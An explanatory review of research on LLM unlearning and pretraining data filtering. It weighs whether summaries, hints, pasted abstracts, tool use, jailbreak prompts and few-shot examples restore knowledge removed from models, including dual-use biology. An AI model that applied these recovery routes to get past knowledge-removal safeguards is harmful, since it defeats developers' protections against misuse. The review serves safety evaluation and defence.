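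The context term also carries a risk, because it trains the unlearned model to match the original model, which retains everything it learned about the authors. The risk is fairly small in Contextual QA, where the passage states the whole answer and the original model has little to add. If a passage covered only part of the answer, the original model would fill in the rest from memory, and training on such passages would teach the unlearned model to do the same. A developer using the method on real documents would have to choose the passages carefully or, where one can be made, use a never-trained model as the target.

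Peng and colleagues repeated the main comparison on PISTOL, a dataset of invented contracts between companies in which facts about one company are linked to facts about others. They unlearned two sets of contracts in separate runs. With the passage present, RMU scored 0.25 on one set and 0.00 on the other, and adding the context term raised these scores to 1.00 and 0.80. NPO's scores rose from 0.65 and 0.75 to 1.00 on both sets. All the scores are multiples of 0.05, so each set probably contained about 20 questions. The context term evidently works on more than one kind of fact, but the researchers again trained the model on the same passages they used in the test.

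A more demanding test would be to train the context term on half of the forgotten authors and evaluate it on passages about the other half. Passages with made-up facts about a forgotten author would also work, since the model couldn't have memorised them.

The researchers also list scale as a limitation. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and their longest contexts were a paragraph or a few sentences. They leave long retrieved documents, collections of documents and multi-turn conversations to later work. Even models that haven't undergone unlearning use their input less reliably as it gets longer, so a repair that is already weaker on a noisy paragraph could do considerably worse on a 50-page report.

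### Unlearned models that look things up

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest independent check in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*. They turned small Qwen models into agents that can call tools such as web search and document retrieval before answering. The forget sets were MUSE's Harry Potter books and RWKU, a benchmark of facts about famous people. The scores below are ROUGE scores out of 100.

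| Forget set and model | Original, no tools | Original, tools | NPO, no tools | NPO, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

With tools, the NPO models scored 6 to 31 per cent below the original model. On RWKU, Chen and colleagues also tested gradient ascent, DPO and a method that trains the model to refuse, and those models scored 10 to 18 per cent below the original. These losses are about the size that Peng and colleagues found for the gentler methods. None of the models collapsed, but Chen and colleagues didn't test RMU.

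The shortfalls probably overstate the damage to the models' ability to use what they read. The original model could draw on its memory of Harry Potter as well as on what it looked up, and even a model never trained on the books would lack that advantage when given the same tools. Part of the shortfall is also unrelated to the forgotten material. On questions that Qwen-3-4B was supposed to keep answering, its score with tools fell from 67.8 to 56.7 after NPO. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on such questions barely changed, from 43.9 to 44.1, and its shortfall on the forget set was only 2 points.

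Chen and colleagues see the recovered answers as a leak to fix, while Peng and colleagues would want the agent to use what it found, but their measurements are compatible. After unlearning with NPO, a model can still use most of what it reads about the forgotten subject.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, ran a similar experiment on TOFU, with records from a memory store placed in the prompt. They describe the store as containing no record of the forgotten authors, so the experiment tests whether unlearned models can use text about the authors they were meant to keep, not text containing the removed facts. Across six unlearned models, built from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the records raised the average score on the kept authors from 34.9 to 56.8. The models had evidently kept their general reading ability, which fits with damage concentrated on the forgotten subject.

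When the models had to search for the information themselves, the average score on retained authors fell to 17.3, and the Qwen models returned an empty answer to between 24 and 58 per cent of the questions, depending on the unlearning method and the set of authors. Lin and colleagues suggest that, for Llama, the search results may have conflicted with the altered knowledge in the weights. But they didn't give the original models the search tool, so these small models may have trouble using it even without unlearning.

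### Damage to single words

The harm can extend to questions that share only a word with the removed facts. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used six methods to make a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They then asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to repeat. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, and the original model correctly answered L. The NPO model answered C, and the RMU model repeated the word "Answer". Only the model unlearned with the researchers' own method, JensUn++, still answered correctly.

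A spelling puzzle is a slightly unfair test because language models process text in tokens and often struggle with individual letters. But the same weakness appeared on a larger set of questions that use words from the forget set in unrelated senses, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. The original model answered 70 per cent correctly, compared with 58 per cent after NPO, 56 after RMU and 42 after gradient difference. Some of the questions require stored knowledge, so the lower scores don't only reflect worse reading.

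*BLUR (2025)* reports a related effect on TOFU, where answers to questions about retained authors got worse when the prompt also contained a question about a forgotten author. For gradient ascent with a retain term, the ROUGE-L score of the retained answers fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Inserting forgotten text into general multiple-choice questions did much less harm to most methods, with RMU the exception. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that inserting pairs of words more typical of the forgotten documents lowered accuracy further than inserting pairs with a looser connection to them.

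This suggests that unlearning often impairs how a model handles a subject's vocabulary, when it should target the facts. A passage about the subject is full of that vocabulary, so a model that has trouble with the word "Challenger" in a spelling question will probably have more trouble with a page about the Challenger disaster.

Suppressing stored knowledge doesn't have to cause this kind of damage. *ParamMute* (2025) turned down internal components linked to answers that contradict a retrieved document, and trained the models to favour the retrieved text. The models then relied less on memory and followed the document more faithfully, though the suppression may not account for all of the improvement. The method was designed to settle conflicts between memory and text, and didn't have to keep the stored facts hidden when the document was absent.

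Both groups that studied the effect of forgotten words in ordinary questions propose remedies that need no passages containing the removed facts. Peleg and colleagues added questions that reuse the forgotten words, and questions on neighbouring subjects, to the retain set. This raised gradient difference's average score on retained questions from 23.8 to 45.2 per cent, closer to the original model's 51.1, but NPO's score fell from 40.8 to 39.8. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* proposes adding random noise during unlearning, which made models more robust to forgotten words in ordinary questions.

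These remedies would suit a developer who can't predict which documents users will supply, because they aim to keep the words themselves usable. But their tests are easier than answering from a document. A model can learn to treat "Challenger" as a harmless word in a question about the ocean and still fail to answer from a passage that describes the shuttle breaking apart. The context term from Peng and colleagues addresses that case directly, for passages the developer already has.

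## Does it help if the model never learned the knowledge?

A prompt can supply knowledge that a model never learned, even though the model has none to recover. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data that excluded text about dangerous biology. The models did little better than chance on questions about the subject, but they scored nearly as well as an ordinary model when the prompt included the relevant research abstract. How much this matters depends on what a model can add to a document the user already has.

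### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

A year before that experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *UnUnlearning* that even perfect removal would leave this gap. They separate axioms, the smallest units of knowledge, from theorems, which combine them. Their example uses six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) to define three animals:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
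- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to reason about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model still has the concepts of cats, size and stripes, since it needs them for other animals. A user can then write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove those concepts as well, but then the model couldn't reason about zebras either.

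In the paper's more serious example, a developer removes every mention of the word "bomb" from the training data. A user then describes a substance with explosive properties under another name, and the model works out a recipe from the chemistry it did learn. Removing that chemistry too would make the model worse at helping with school chemistry essays, which the developer also wants it to do.

The paper states the condition in symbols. Let M be the original model, M̂ the unlearned model and X̂ the material that the developer wanted to remove. Ununlearning has succeeded if some prompt gives

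M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

In words, the unlearned model with the prompt responds to that material about as the original model does without it.

This condition puts no limit on what the prompt may contain. A one-line definition of a tiger can satisfy it if the model works out the rest, but so can a prompt that states every answer in full, which the model only has to copy. A developer would probably worry much more about the first case, because the model works out most of the answer itself. A limit on the information in the prompt, like the injection budget that Feng and colleagues proposed for tests of unlearning, would help to tell the cases apart.

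Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to content regulation, where a developer wants a model to be unable to do something, and they explicitly exclude privacy. This matters because unlearning for privacy usually aims to match a model retrained without the data, and that model would also answer from a record that a user pasted into the prompt.

The paper contains no experiments, and one step in its reasoning is too strong. It argues that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse, because no unlearning method can remove knowledge better than never training on it. That is right about what the weights contain, but approximate unlearning can also damage a model's ability to understand text about the subject, which helps if the developer only wants to prevent harmful output.

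Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what users send to a model and what it sends back. They expect such filters to have limits, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. They also consider teaching a model that certain knowledge is off limits, but a user could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and a malicious user might learn from a refusal which recipes are dangerous.

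### Reading about an unfamiliar subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained extra scientific and instructional text. They used Llama 3.3 70B to build a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's collection of papers on dual-use biology.

Their strong filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent in the final stage. The weak filter was identical in the main stage, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored nearly half of them. Both filters removed plenty of harmless text because the blocklist included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells".

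The table shows the results, in per cent, without any supplied text. For the biology questions, the researchers scored each answer option separately, and chance is about 25 per cent.

| Training data | WMDP biology | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 26.8 | 44.8 |

For the open-book test, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in the same collection of papers. Each question had to have a single correct answer that experts would know without the abstract. It also had to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial for them with it. The models answered the questions closed-book and open-book.

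O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored close to chance without the abstracts and close to the unfiltered model with them. The low score without the abstracts shows that the model used few of the shortcuts that inflate scores on WMDP's own questions, so the abstracts must account for nearly all of the improvement.

The filtered model still did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that models may perform best with knowledge in both the weights and the prompt. The filtered model may also have understood the abstracts a little less well because it was trained on much less text about the subject. Testing both models on abstracts with made-up findings would help separate these explanations. If the gap persisted, poorer comprehension would be the more likely cause.

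The researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed subject, and the models still scored below the unfiltered one on WMDP. In the open-book test, a single abstract in the prompt nearly closed the gap, although it only helped with the question it answered. Filtering therefore protects much better against someone who wants to train a whole field of knowledge back into the weights than against someone who can put the relevant text in the prompt.

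The filtered models had seen relatively few documents full of virology terms, yet they could still use abstracts that contained them. So the severe damage that some unlearning methods do to a model's reading ability probably comes from the extra training, not from unfamiliar vocabulary.

A more thorough filter might still make a model worse at understanding documents in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues kept documents with only one blocked term, so their models would have seen much of the vocabulary. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models of up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual tokens. In one version, the model saw medical words during training but was never trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the words.

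The second version should leave a model much less able to read a medical document, because it has hardly seen the words. This is only a prediction, since Rathi and Radford tested their models with questions alone and with fine-tuning, not with documents in the prompt. Their filtered models' answers to health questions are consistent with it, though. The models could repeat medical words from the question but almost always misused them, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

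The open-book test was easy because it supplied exactly the right abstract, with no misleading or irrelevant text around it, and the model only had to choose from a list. But the models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of WMDP's biology questions right, and they did no instruction tuning. A stronger model trained on equally filtered data would probably make better use of the same abstract.

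O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit breaking, which is further training that disrupts how a model internally processes text on the dangerous subject. Filtered models with circuit breaking were less likely to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. Peng and colleagues would consider this a loss of contextual utility, but O'Brien and colleagues consider it a second layer of defence when the subject is dangerous biology. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined further training with supplied text.

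A filtered model can also learn to refuse questions about the filtered topic. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on text with medical words replaced by placeholders refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary ones. They suggest that the filtered model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Pasted documents would be a harder test, since a user can define the unfamiliar words in the prompt.

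### Sixteen worked examples

O'Brien and colleagues also tested few-shot examples, placing 16 questions and answers from outside the test set before each test question. With these examples, the filtered models got fewer questions right than the unfiltered model, but more than the models with circuit breaking. The filtered models resisted the examples best when the researchers scored each answer option separately. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them resist the examples too.

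Examples may help a model with almost nothing to recover by teaching it how to take the test. A failed experiment by the same team supports this explanation. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information and added the rewritten papers to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models more ignorant. Instead, the models' scores often went up. Accurate facts can't explain the increase, and the researchers suspect that the text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions. Sixteen real questions with correct answers could easily have a similar effect.

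The filter probably also let through some text on the subject, since the blocklist caught about 98 per cent of the targets in tests on labelled documents. Even small amounts can matter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents with occasional French phrases, could produce some basic French when given suitable context. A filtered model therefore only approximates one that never saw the subject, and a small part of its gain from examples could come from resurfaced knowledge.

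Filtering training data protects less well against examples in the prompt when the goal is to remove a behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found them vulnerable to few-shot examples. They suspect that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents. Toxic language and compliance with harmful requests don't require precise facts, so a few examples may be enough to bring them out.

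### What the model adds to a document

O'Brien and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about supplied text. If a model can search for harmful information, the user can run the same search, so the model is likely to add little. A user who already has the document needs even less help.

This is convincing for the questions tested. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert could trivially answer from the abstract, so a person with the abstract wouldn't need the model. For the same reason, the test can't show whether a filtered model would help someone with a harder document.

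Specialist papers usually assume background knowledge and leave out steps that experts take for granted. A model might greatly help a reader who can't follow one by explaining the terms, comparing the paper with others and answering follow-up questions. The bomb example from Shumailov and colleagues is an extreme case, because the user supplies only a description and the model supplies the chemistry. A model can also save search time. An agent that reads 200 papers and finds the useful one has saved its user weeks, even if the user could have done the same.

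Filtering virology out of the training data should make a model worse at explaining a virology paper. The explanation takes a background in virology, and filtering removes much of that, though it leaves general reasoning, basic chemistry and the ability to summarise. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models should be largest when the paper itself contains the least explanation.

A trial could measure this by giving three groups of novices the same document and the same harmless stand-in task. One group works alone, one has a filtered model, and one has an unfiltered model. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of the first group complete the task, 35 per cent of the second and 60 per cent of the third. The filtered model has then raised the completion rate by 15 percentage points over the document alone. Filtering has prevented a further rise of 25 points, which might well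 make filtering worthwhile.

The argument about limited help concerns only the 15 points. If that figure were close to zero, supplied documents would hardly weaken the case for filtering. If it were large, filtering could still be worthwhile, but a developer would need another defence against users who have the documents. Multiple-choice scores can't show which is true, because they don't measure what the person could do alone.

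On balance, the argument works well for looking up a fact and poorly for applying a method. It also gets weaker as models improve, because a better reasoner can do more with the same short definition. Shumailov and colleagues add that it is unclear who should be held responsible if a user supplies one harmless fact and the model combines it with others to reach a dangerous conclusion.

### Documents for trusted users

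A model's ability to use documents on a subject removed from its training data can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for trusted users. A vaccine researcher would then get help with virology papers, while other users would have a model with little knowledge of the subject and no access to the database.

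This arrangement only works if the company runs the model on its own servers. If anyone can download the weights, anyone can attach a database to them. An untrusted user who already has a paper can also paste it into the prompt, so the arrangement makes much more sense for unpublished or restricted material than for papers that a web search would find.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes putting the restricted knowledge in a removable part of the model instead. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. During training, text on virology always updates the virology modules but updates the shared weights only some of the time, so most of the virology knowledge collects in the modules. The developer can switch them on for trusted users and off for everyone else. With four subjects, one training run gives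 16 possible configurations, whereas filtering would need a separate model for each (Anthropic, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*). Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

A module should be more useful than a database for explanation or advice, because it provides background knowledge that no single document contains. It may also work better with imperfect labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training text, the filtered models predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through training. GRAM with its modules off did only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through. This matters for relearning because a model could later recover any knowledge that the filter missed.

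But a GRAM model with its modules off would presumably still read a pasted document much as a filtered model does. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar method, which confines a subject to a small set of weights and then deletes them. A small model trained on Wikipedia needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover the biology removed this way, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU. The researchers still expect the method to be as vulnerable as filtering to information supplied in the prompt, and recommend using it alongside other defences.

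### What developers have tested

Developers have published much more on how models trained on filtered data answer questions without documents, and on how they respond to fine-tuning, than on their open-book performance. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). Chance is 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The prompts included worked examples, so the reduction survived at least some few-shot prompting. The researchers ran no open-book test and left to future work how much ability prompting or fine-tuning could restore.

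OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its two models with downloadable weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and cut several biology datasets by about half. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a worst-case test in which OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might. OpenAI concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" capability threshold for biological, chemical and cyber risks. This conclusion concerns the model as a whole and doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

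O'Brien and colleagues complained in August 2025, shortly before Anthropic published its results, that developers who mentioned filtering gave no precise measure of its effect. Their co-author Stella Biderman blamed the secrecy on competition and copyright worries in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Later research with Anthropic's involvement has been more open about methods, but the main experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues still measure what a model can do without a document, before or after fine-tuning. An open-book test would be easy to add, since it needs no new training and O'Brien and colleagues have already shown how to generate the questions.

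## Do summaries and partial hints bring back what they leave out?

Summaries and partial hints sometimes bring back what they leave out, but usually not much of it. In experiments so far, a short summary or a broad hint raised unlearned models' average scores a little, and the large gains came when the hint contained most of the answer. Related context should be the cleanest test of resurfacing, but it is hard to keep every useful word out of a summary.

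### The Harry Potter summaries

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, ran an early version of this test and called it in-context relearning. They took the Who's Harry Potter model and put one of three texts in front of each test prompt:

- A one-paragraph summary of 65 words, which names Harry, Hermione, Ron, Hogwarts and Voldemort.
- A three-paragraph summary of about 360 words.
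- The first few lines of the first book.

GPT-4 wrote both summaries. The researchers aimed to keep the answers to the test prompts out of the summaries because they wanted to bring back knowledge that the summaries didn't contain.

They measured the effect with the Familiarity score, which Eldan and Russinovich had devised for the same model. Each test prompt is the start of a passage set in the Harry Potter world, and the model continues it for 20 tokens. GPT-4 then grades the continuation from 0 to 3. A grade of 3 means that it contains a name or detail unique to Harry Potter, and a grade of 2 means that it only has typical themes, such as wizards. In both cases, the prompt must not already contain or hint at the material. A grade of 1 is for what might be a lucky guess. If n₃ and n₂ are the numbers of continuations with grades 3 and 2, and N is the total number, then

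Familiarity = (n₃ + 0.2 × n₂) / N

Grades of 1 and 0 add nothing to the score. With no text added to the prompt, the unlearned model scored 0.09, 77 per cent below the original Llama-2. On the 300 prompts that Eldan and Russinovich wrote, that score could come from 27 continuations that name something unmistakable or from 135 that only turn to magic.

The summaries and the opening lines all raised the unlearned model's score above 0.09, closer to the original model's score but still below it in every condition. Lynch and colleagues conclude that some knowledge survived unlearning and that a little general context could recover it.

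If that is right, very little text is needed, since a user could type the short summary in a couple of minutes. The long summary is weak evidence of what more text would add. It is more than five times as long, but it introduces only a few new terms, such as Dumbledore and "Muggles", and much of it is about the books' themes and popularity.

### Recovered knowledge or copied names?

The grading leaves a gap in this argument. Lynch and colleagues told GPT-4 to count only references that didn't appear in the prompt, but they don't say whether the prompt they showed it included the summary. If it didn't, even a model never trained on Harry Potter could copy "Hermione" from the summary and earn a full point whenever the test prompt didn't mention her. It could also earn 0.2 points for writing about magic, having picked up the subject of wizards from the summary.

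The opening lines are better evidence, because they describe Harry's non-magical relatives and don't mention Hogwarts, Hermione or Voldemort. If those names appeared in a continuation, they probably came from the model's weights.

It is useful to check how much the original model gains from the same kind of text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), which is mainly about making models robust to jailbreak prompts, gives Familiarity scores for both the original and unlearned models. The jailbreak prompts in the table are designed to get a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse.

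| Model | No added text | Jailbreak prompt | Summary | Text from the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 |

The summary raised the unlearned model's score by 0.027, well outside the reported error. On 300 prompts, that would be about eight more continuations with a clear Harry Potter name, or 40 more with only a magical theme. The original model's score rose more, by 0.042. Whether the summary weakened the unlearning therefore depends on whether we compare the scores by ratio or by difference. The unlearned model's score rose from 8 to 12 per cent of the original model's, but the absolute gap between them grew slightly, from 0.489 to 0.504.

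By contrast, text from the books raised the original model's score by 0.172 but had no measurable effect on the unlearned model, whose score fell by less than the margin of error. This conflicts with what Lynch and colleagues found for the opening lines of the first book. The two experiments may have used different excerpts, and small changes in grading can matter a lot when scores are this low. Eldan and Russinovich measured 0.007 for the unlearned model, while the later experiments measured 0.09 and 0.044, so absolute scores from different papers aren't comparable.

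The model's training may explain why text from the books failed to restore the unlearned knowledge. The model was trained to continue passages from the books with generic words, such as "Jack" where the book has "Harry", and a prompt with more book text resembles those passages. But the training data also included invented discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about the books, so summaries weren't entirely unfamiliar either.

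Some of the summary's modest gain may come from telling the model that the subject is Harry Potter, rather than from the summary's details. The prompts in the jailbreak column raised the unlearned model's score by 0.015, more than half of the summary's effect. Lynch and colleagues also saw modest increases from jailbreaks, although theirs contained no facts about the plot or characters. One simply told the model that it knew everything about Harry Potter.

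Researchers could separate these effects with little extra work by grading the continuations again and ignoring every name that appears in the summary. They could also rename the characters in the summary, for example from Hermione to "Rosalind", and see which name the model uses.

### Trivia without any context

Lynch and colleagues also asked the models trivia questions with no summary in the prompt, drawn from a set of 1,239 that the researchers made with GPT-4. A typical question asks for the name of Harry's owl. The unlearned model did about as well as the original. It did slightly better when writing short answers, and when the models chose between two answers, the gap between them was much smaller than on Familiarity.

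A model can often guess the right answer to a two-option question, but it would rarely produce "Hedwig" by chance. The model evidently still had many of the facts and could give them when asked directly. Lynch and colleagues suspect that Familiarity makes this unlearning method look more effective than it is, because the method trains a model to avoid Harry Potter vocabulary when it continues a story, and a high Familiarity score requires that vocabulary.

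If the model could already name the owl, a summary that gets it to mention the owl in a story has made it more likely to use the fact in one kind of text, but hasn't restored a lost fact. The rise in Familiarity may still count as resurfacing, because the names came from the weights, but the low score before the summary overstated how much the model had forgotten.

Eldan and Russinovich had noticed small leaks of this sort. When asked for famous fictional schools, their model listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" but credited it to a "Harry Hex" series by a different author. They describe the leaks as Wikipedia-level knowledge that wouldn't require reading the books. The summaries are at about the same level, so they may be best at drawing out the knowledge that the unlearning covered least well.

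### A sentence of background

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) includes hints in a larger benchmark covering 200 famous people. It has 2,879 direct questions and 6,984 "adversarial" ones, which GPT-4 wrote in nine styles meant to draw out forgotten facts. Two of the styles put information about the person before the question. In a background hint, this is a true statement. For example, a statement about Stephen King's influence on horror and his National Medal of Arts comes before a question whose answer is his pseudonym, Richard Bachman. In an in-context learning probe, the information is another question about the person, with its answer.

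The table gives ROUGE scores out of 100, averaged over 100 people. The unlearned models forgot one person at a time. Refusal training teaches the model to say that it doesn't know.

| Method | Llama-3-8B, direct | Llama-3-8B, adversarial | Phi-3 Mini, direct | Phi-3 Mini, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4 | 77.7 | 47.4 | 55.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 31.6 | 46.7 | 14.3 | 26.3 |
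| DPO | 38.5 | 41.6 | 19.1 | 29.9 |
| NPO | 21.0 | 24.8 | 16.9 | 27.3 |
| Refusal training | 13.4 | 22.8 | 46.6 | 55.4 |

On Llama-3, the adversarial questions raised the gradient ascent model's score by 15 points and the refusal-trained model's by 9, compared with about 1 for the original model. The DPO and NPO models gained only 3 to 4 points. On Phi-3, the unlearned models gained 9 to 12 points, but the original gained 8, so most of the apparent recovery there arose because the adversarial questions were easier for Phi-3.

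These figures combine all nine styles, including multiple choice, which puts the correct answer in the prompt. Jin and colleagues name four styles as effective: multiple choice, requests or commands before the question, encouraging phrases such as "the answer is" after it, and reversed questions that describe the person and ask for the name. Background hints and answered examples are not on that list, though they may still have had some effect. The benchmark provides no evidence that a sentence of background works better than pressing the model for an answer.

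A correct answer after an answered example also doesn't always show that the example restored lost knowledge. One probe contains an example giving the fraternity Mark Cuban joined at the University of Pittsburgh, followed by a question about where he transferred after his first year. The models unlearned with gradient ascent, DPO and NPO all correctly answered Indiana University, although the NPO model then rambled about Mark Zuckerberg. The answer wasn't in the prompt, so it almost certainly came from the weights. But Jin and colleagues don't show what the models answered without the example. Gradient ascent and DPO had left other facts about Cuban intact, including his television show, so the example may not have restored anything.

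GPT-4 wrote the hinted questions separately from the direct ones, so the two sets don't match fact for fact. Asking each hinted question again without its background sentence would fix this, and anyone could do it with the published data.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) tests whether a model can identify or describe a forgotten subject from an indirect clue. Some prompts introduce the clue gradually through a simulated conversation, and others combine it with a request to answer in another language. A determined user might try similar prompts, but they change two things at once, so if a model recovers the knowledge, the cause could be the clue or simply the conversation or change of language.

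### Pointing at words already in the question

The weakest hint adds no information about the subject. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* tests such a hint by telling the unlearned model to focus on certain keywords in the question. To find the keywords, the researchers remove each word from the question in turn and pick the words whose removal makes the original model least likely to give its answer.

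This recovered an average of 51 per cent of the answers about BBC news articles and 31 per cent of those about the Harry Potter books across six unlearning methods. RMU resisted best, with 10 and 14 per cent recovered. Task vectors resisted least, with 83 and 50 per cent. That method trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights.

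Those effects are large for an instruction that contains no new facts, and larger than any the Harry Potter summaries achieved. But the researchers tried different combinations of keywords on each question, which gave the model several chances to be right. Five keywords can form 31 combinations. On WMDP's four-option questions, emphasis recovered between 40 and 65 per cent of the answers after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or task vectors. At least one of two random guesses would be right 44 per cent of the time, and at least one of four 68 per cent of the time, so those results are weak evidence of knowledge.

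The news results are less likely to be luck, because the model had to write out answers such as a pay rise of 6.5 per cent. But a user would need the original model to find the keywords, and would need to know the right answer to tell which combination worked. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that the knowledge remains than that an ordinary user could recover it.

### From a broad hint to a full explanation

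Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, varied the strength of the hint. They made three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters forget 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time, and asked each model to write a program for a task that called for the forgotten algorithm. The program had to give correct results within a time limit that ruled out slower methods. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level, and could revise a failed program over up to 20 rounds.

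With no hint, the model saw only the task. The high-level hint described the general approach, and the step-by-step hint explained the whole algorithm in ordinary language. The step-by-step hint therefore contains the answer, and only the high-level one comes close to a partial hint. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the 20 algorithms.

| Model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
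|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, unlearned | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, original | 80.7 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, unlearned | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, original | 38.0 | 39.6 | 44.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B, unlearned | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 |

The high-level hint closed 23 per cent of the gap between the unlearned and original Qwen Thinking models, 16 per cent for Qwen Instruct and 5 per cent for Gemma. The step-by-step hint closed at least three-quarters of the gap for all three. Recovery rose slowly until the prompt included the algorithm, then steeply, as one would expect if most of the improvement came from information supplied in the prompt.

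The averages combine very different results for different algorithms. On Qwen Instruct, the high-level hint raised the success rate for Bellman–Ford from 0 to 84 per cent, which accounts for more than half of the model's average gain. Bellman–Ford finds the shortest routes through a network by repeatedly going over every link and checking whether it shortens a route. This central idea is so short that it is hard to hint at the algorithm without nearly stating it. By contrast, the high-level hint did not help Qwen Thinking with the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which reconstructs a text from a rearranged version of it. The model never succeeded with no hint or a high-level hint, but always succeeded with the full explanation.

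A model can also work out an algorithm by reasoning, which it can't do for a fact such as the occupation of an invented author's father. A model that has truly lost Bellman–Ford might therefore reinvent it from a good hint. Zhao and colleagues wanted to study this ability, and they used unlearning because training a model without the algorithms would have cost too much. Without such a model for comparison, the gain from a high-level hint could come from resurfaced knowledge, reasoning or both. Results from the original models can't settle the question, partly because those models already succeeded almost every time on many of the algorithms and had little room to improve.

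Hints sometimes made the original models worse. On the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs, the original Qwen Thinking model's success rate fell from 45 per cent without a hint to 10 per cent with the high-level hint and 2 per cent with the step-by-step one. The unlearned model scored 0 per cent without a hint, 0 with the high-level hint and 24 with the step-by-step one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the original model normally recalls the algorithm whole, but makes mistakes when following a description. An unlearned model can therefore outperform the original when both receive a detailed hint, even if the unlearned model has recovered none of its lost knowledge.

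Another of their experiments suggests that a single word could matter more than a description. They left the weights of four models unchanged but blocked the tokens that begin algorithm names, so the models couldn't write "Dijkstra" or "Stoer–Wagner" while reasoning. The average success rate fell by 23 percentage points. Qwen Thinking's success rate with Stoer–Wagner, which finds the cheapest way to cut a network in two, fell from 70 per cent to zero. The blocked tokens also appear in ordinary words, but scores on general mathematics and coding tests fell by only 4 to 6 points, too little to explain most of the drop.

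If a model relies on a name to recall an algorithm, the name alone might be a very efficient hint. It might also fail, because Zhao and colleagues specifically trained the models during unlearning not to connect the name with the method. Testing the name alone, then the name with a broad description, would show which part of a hint matters.

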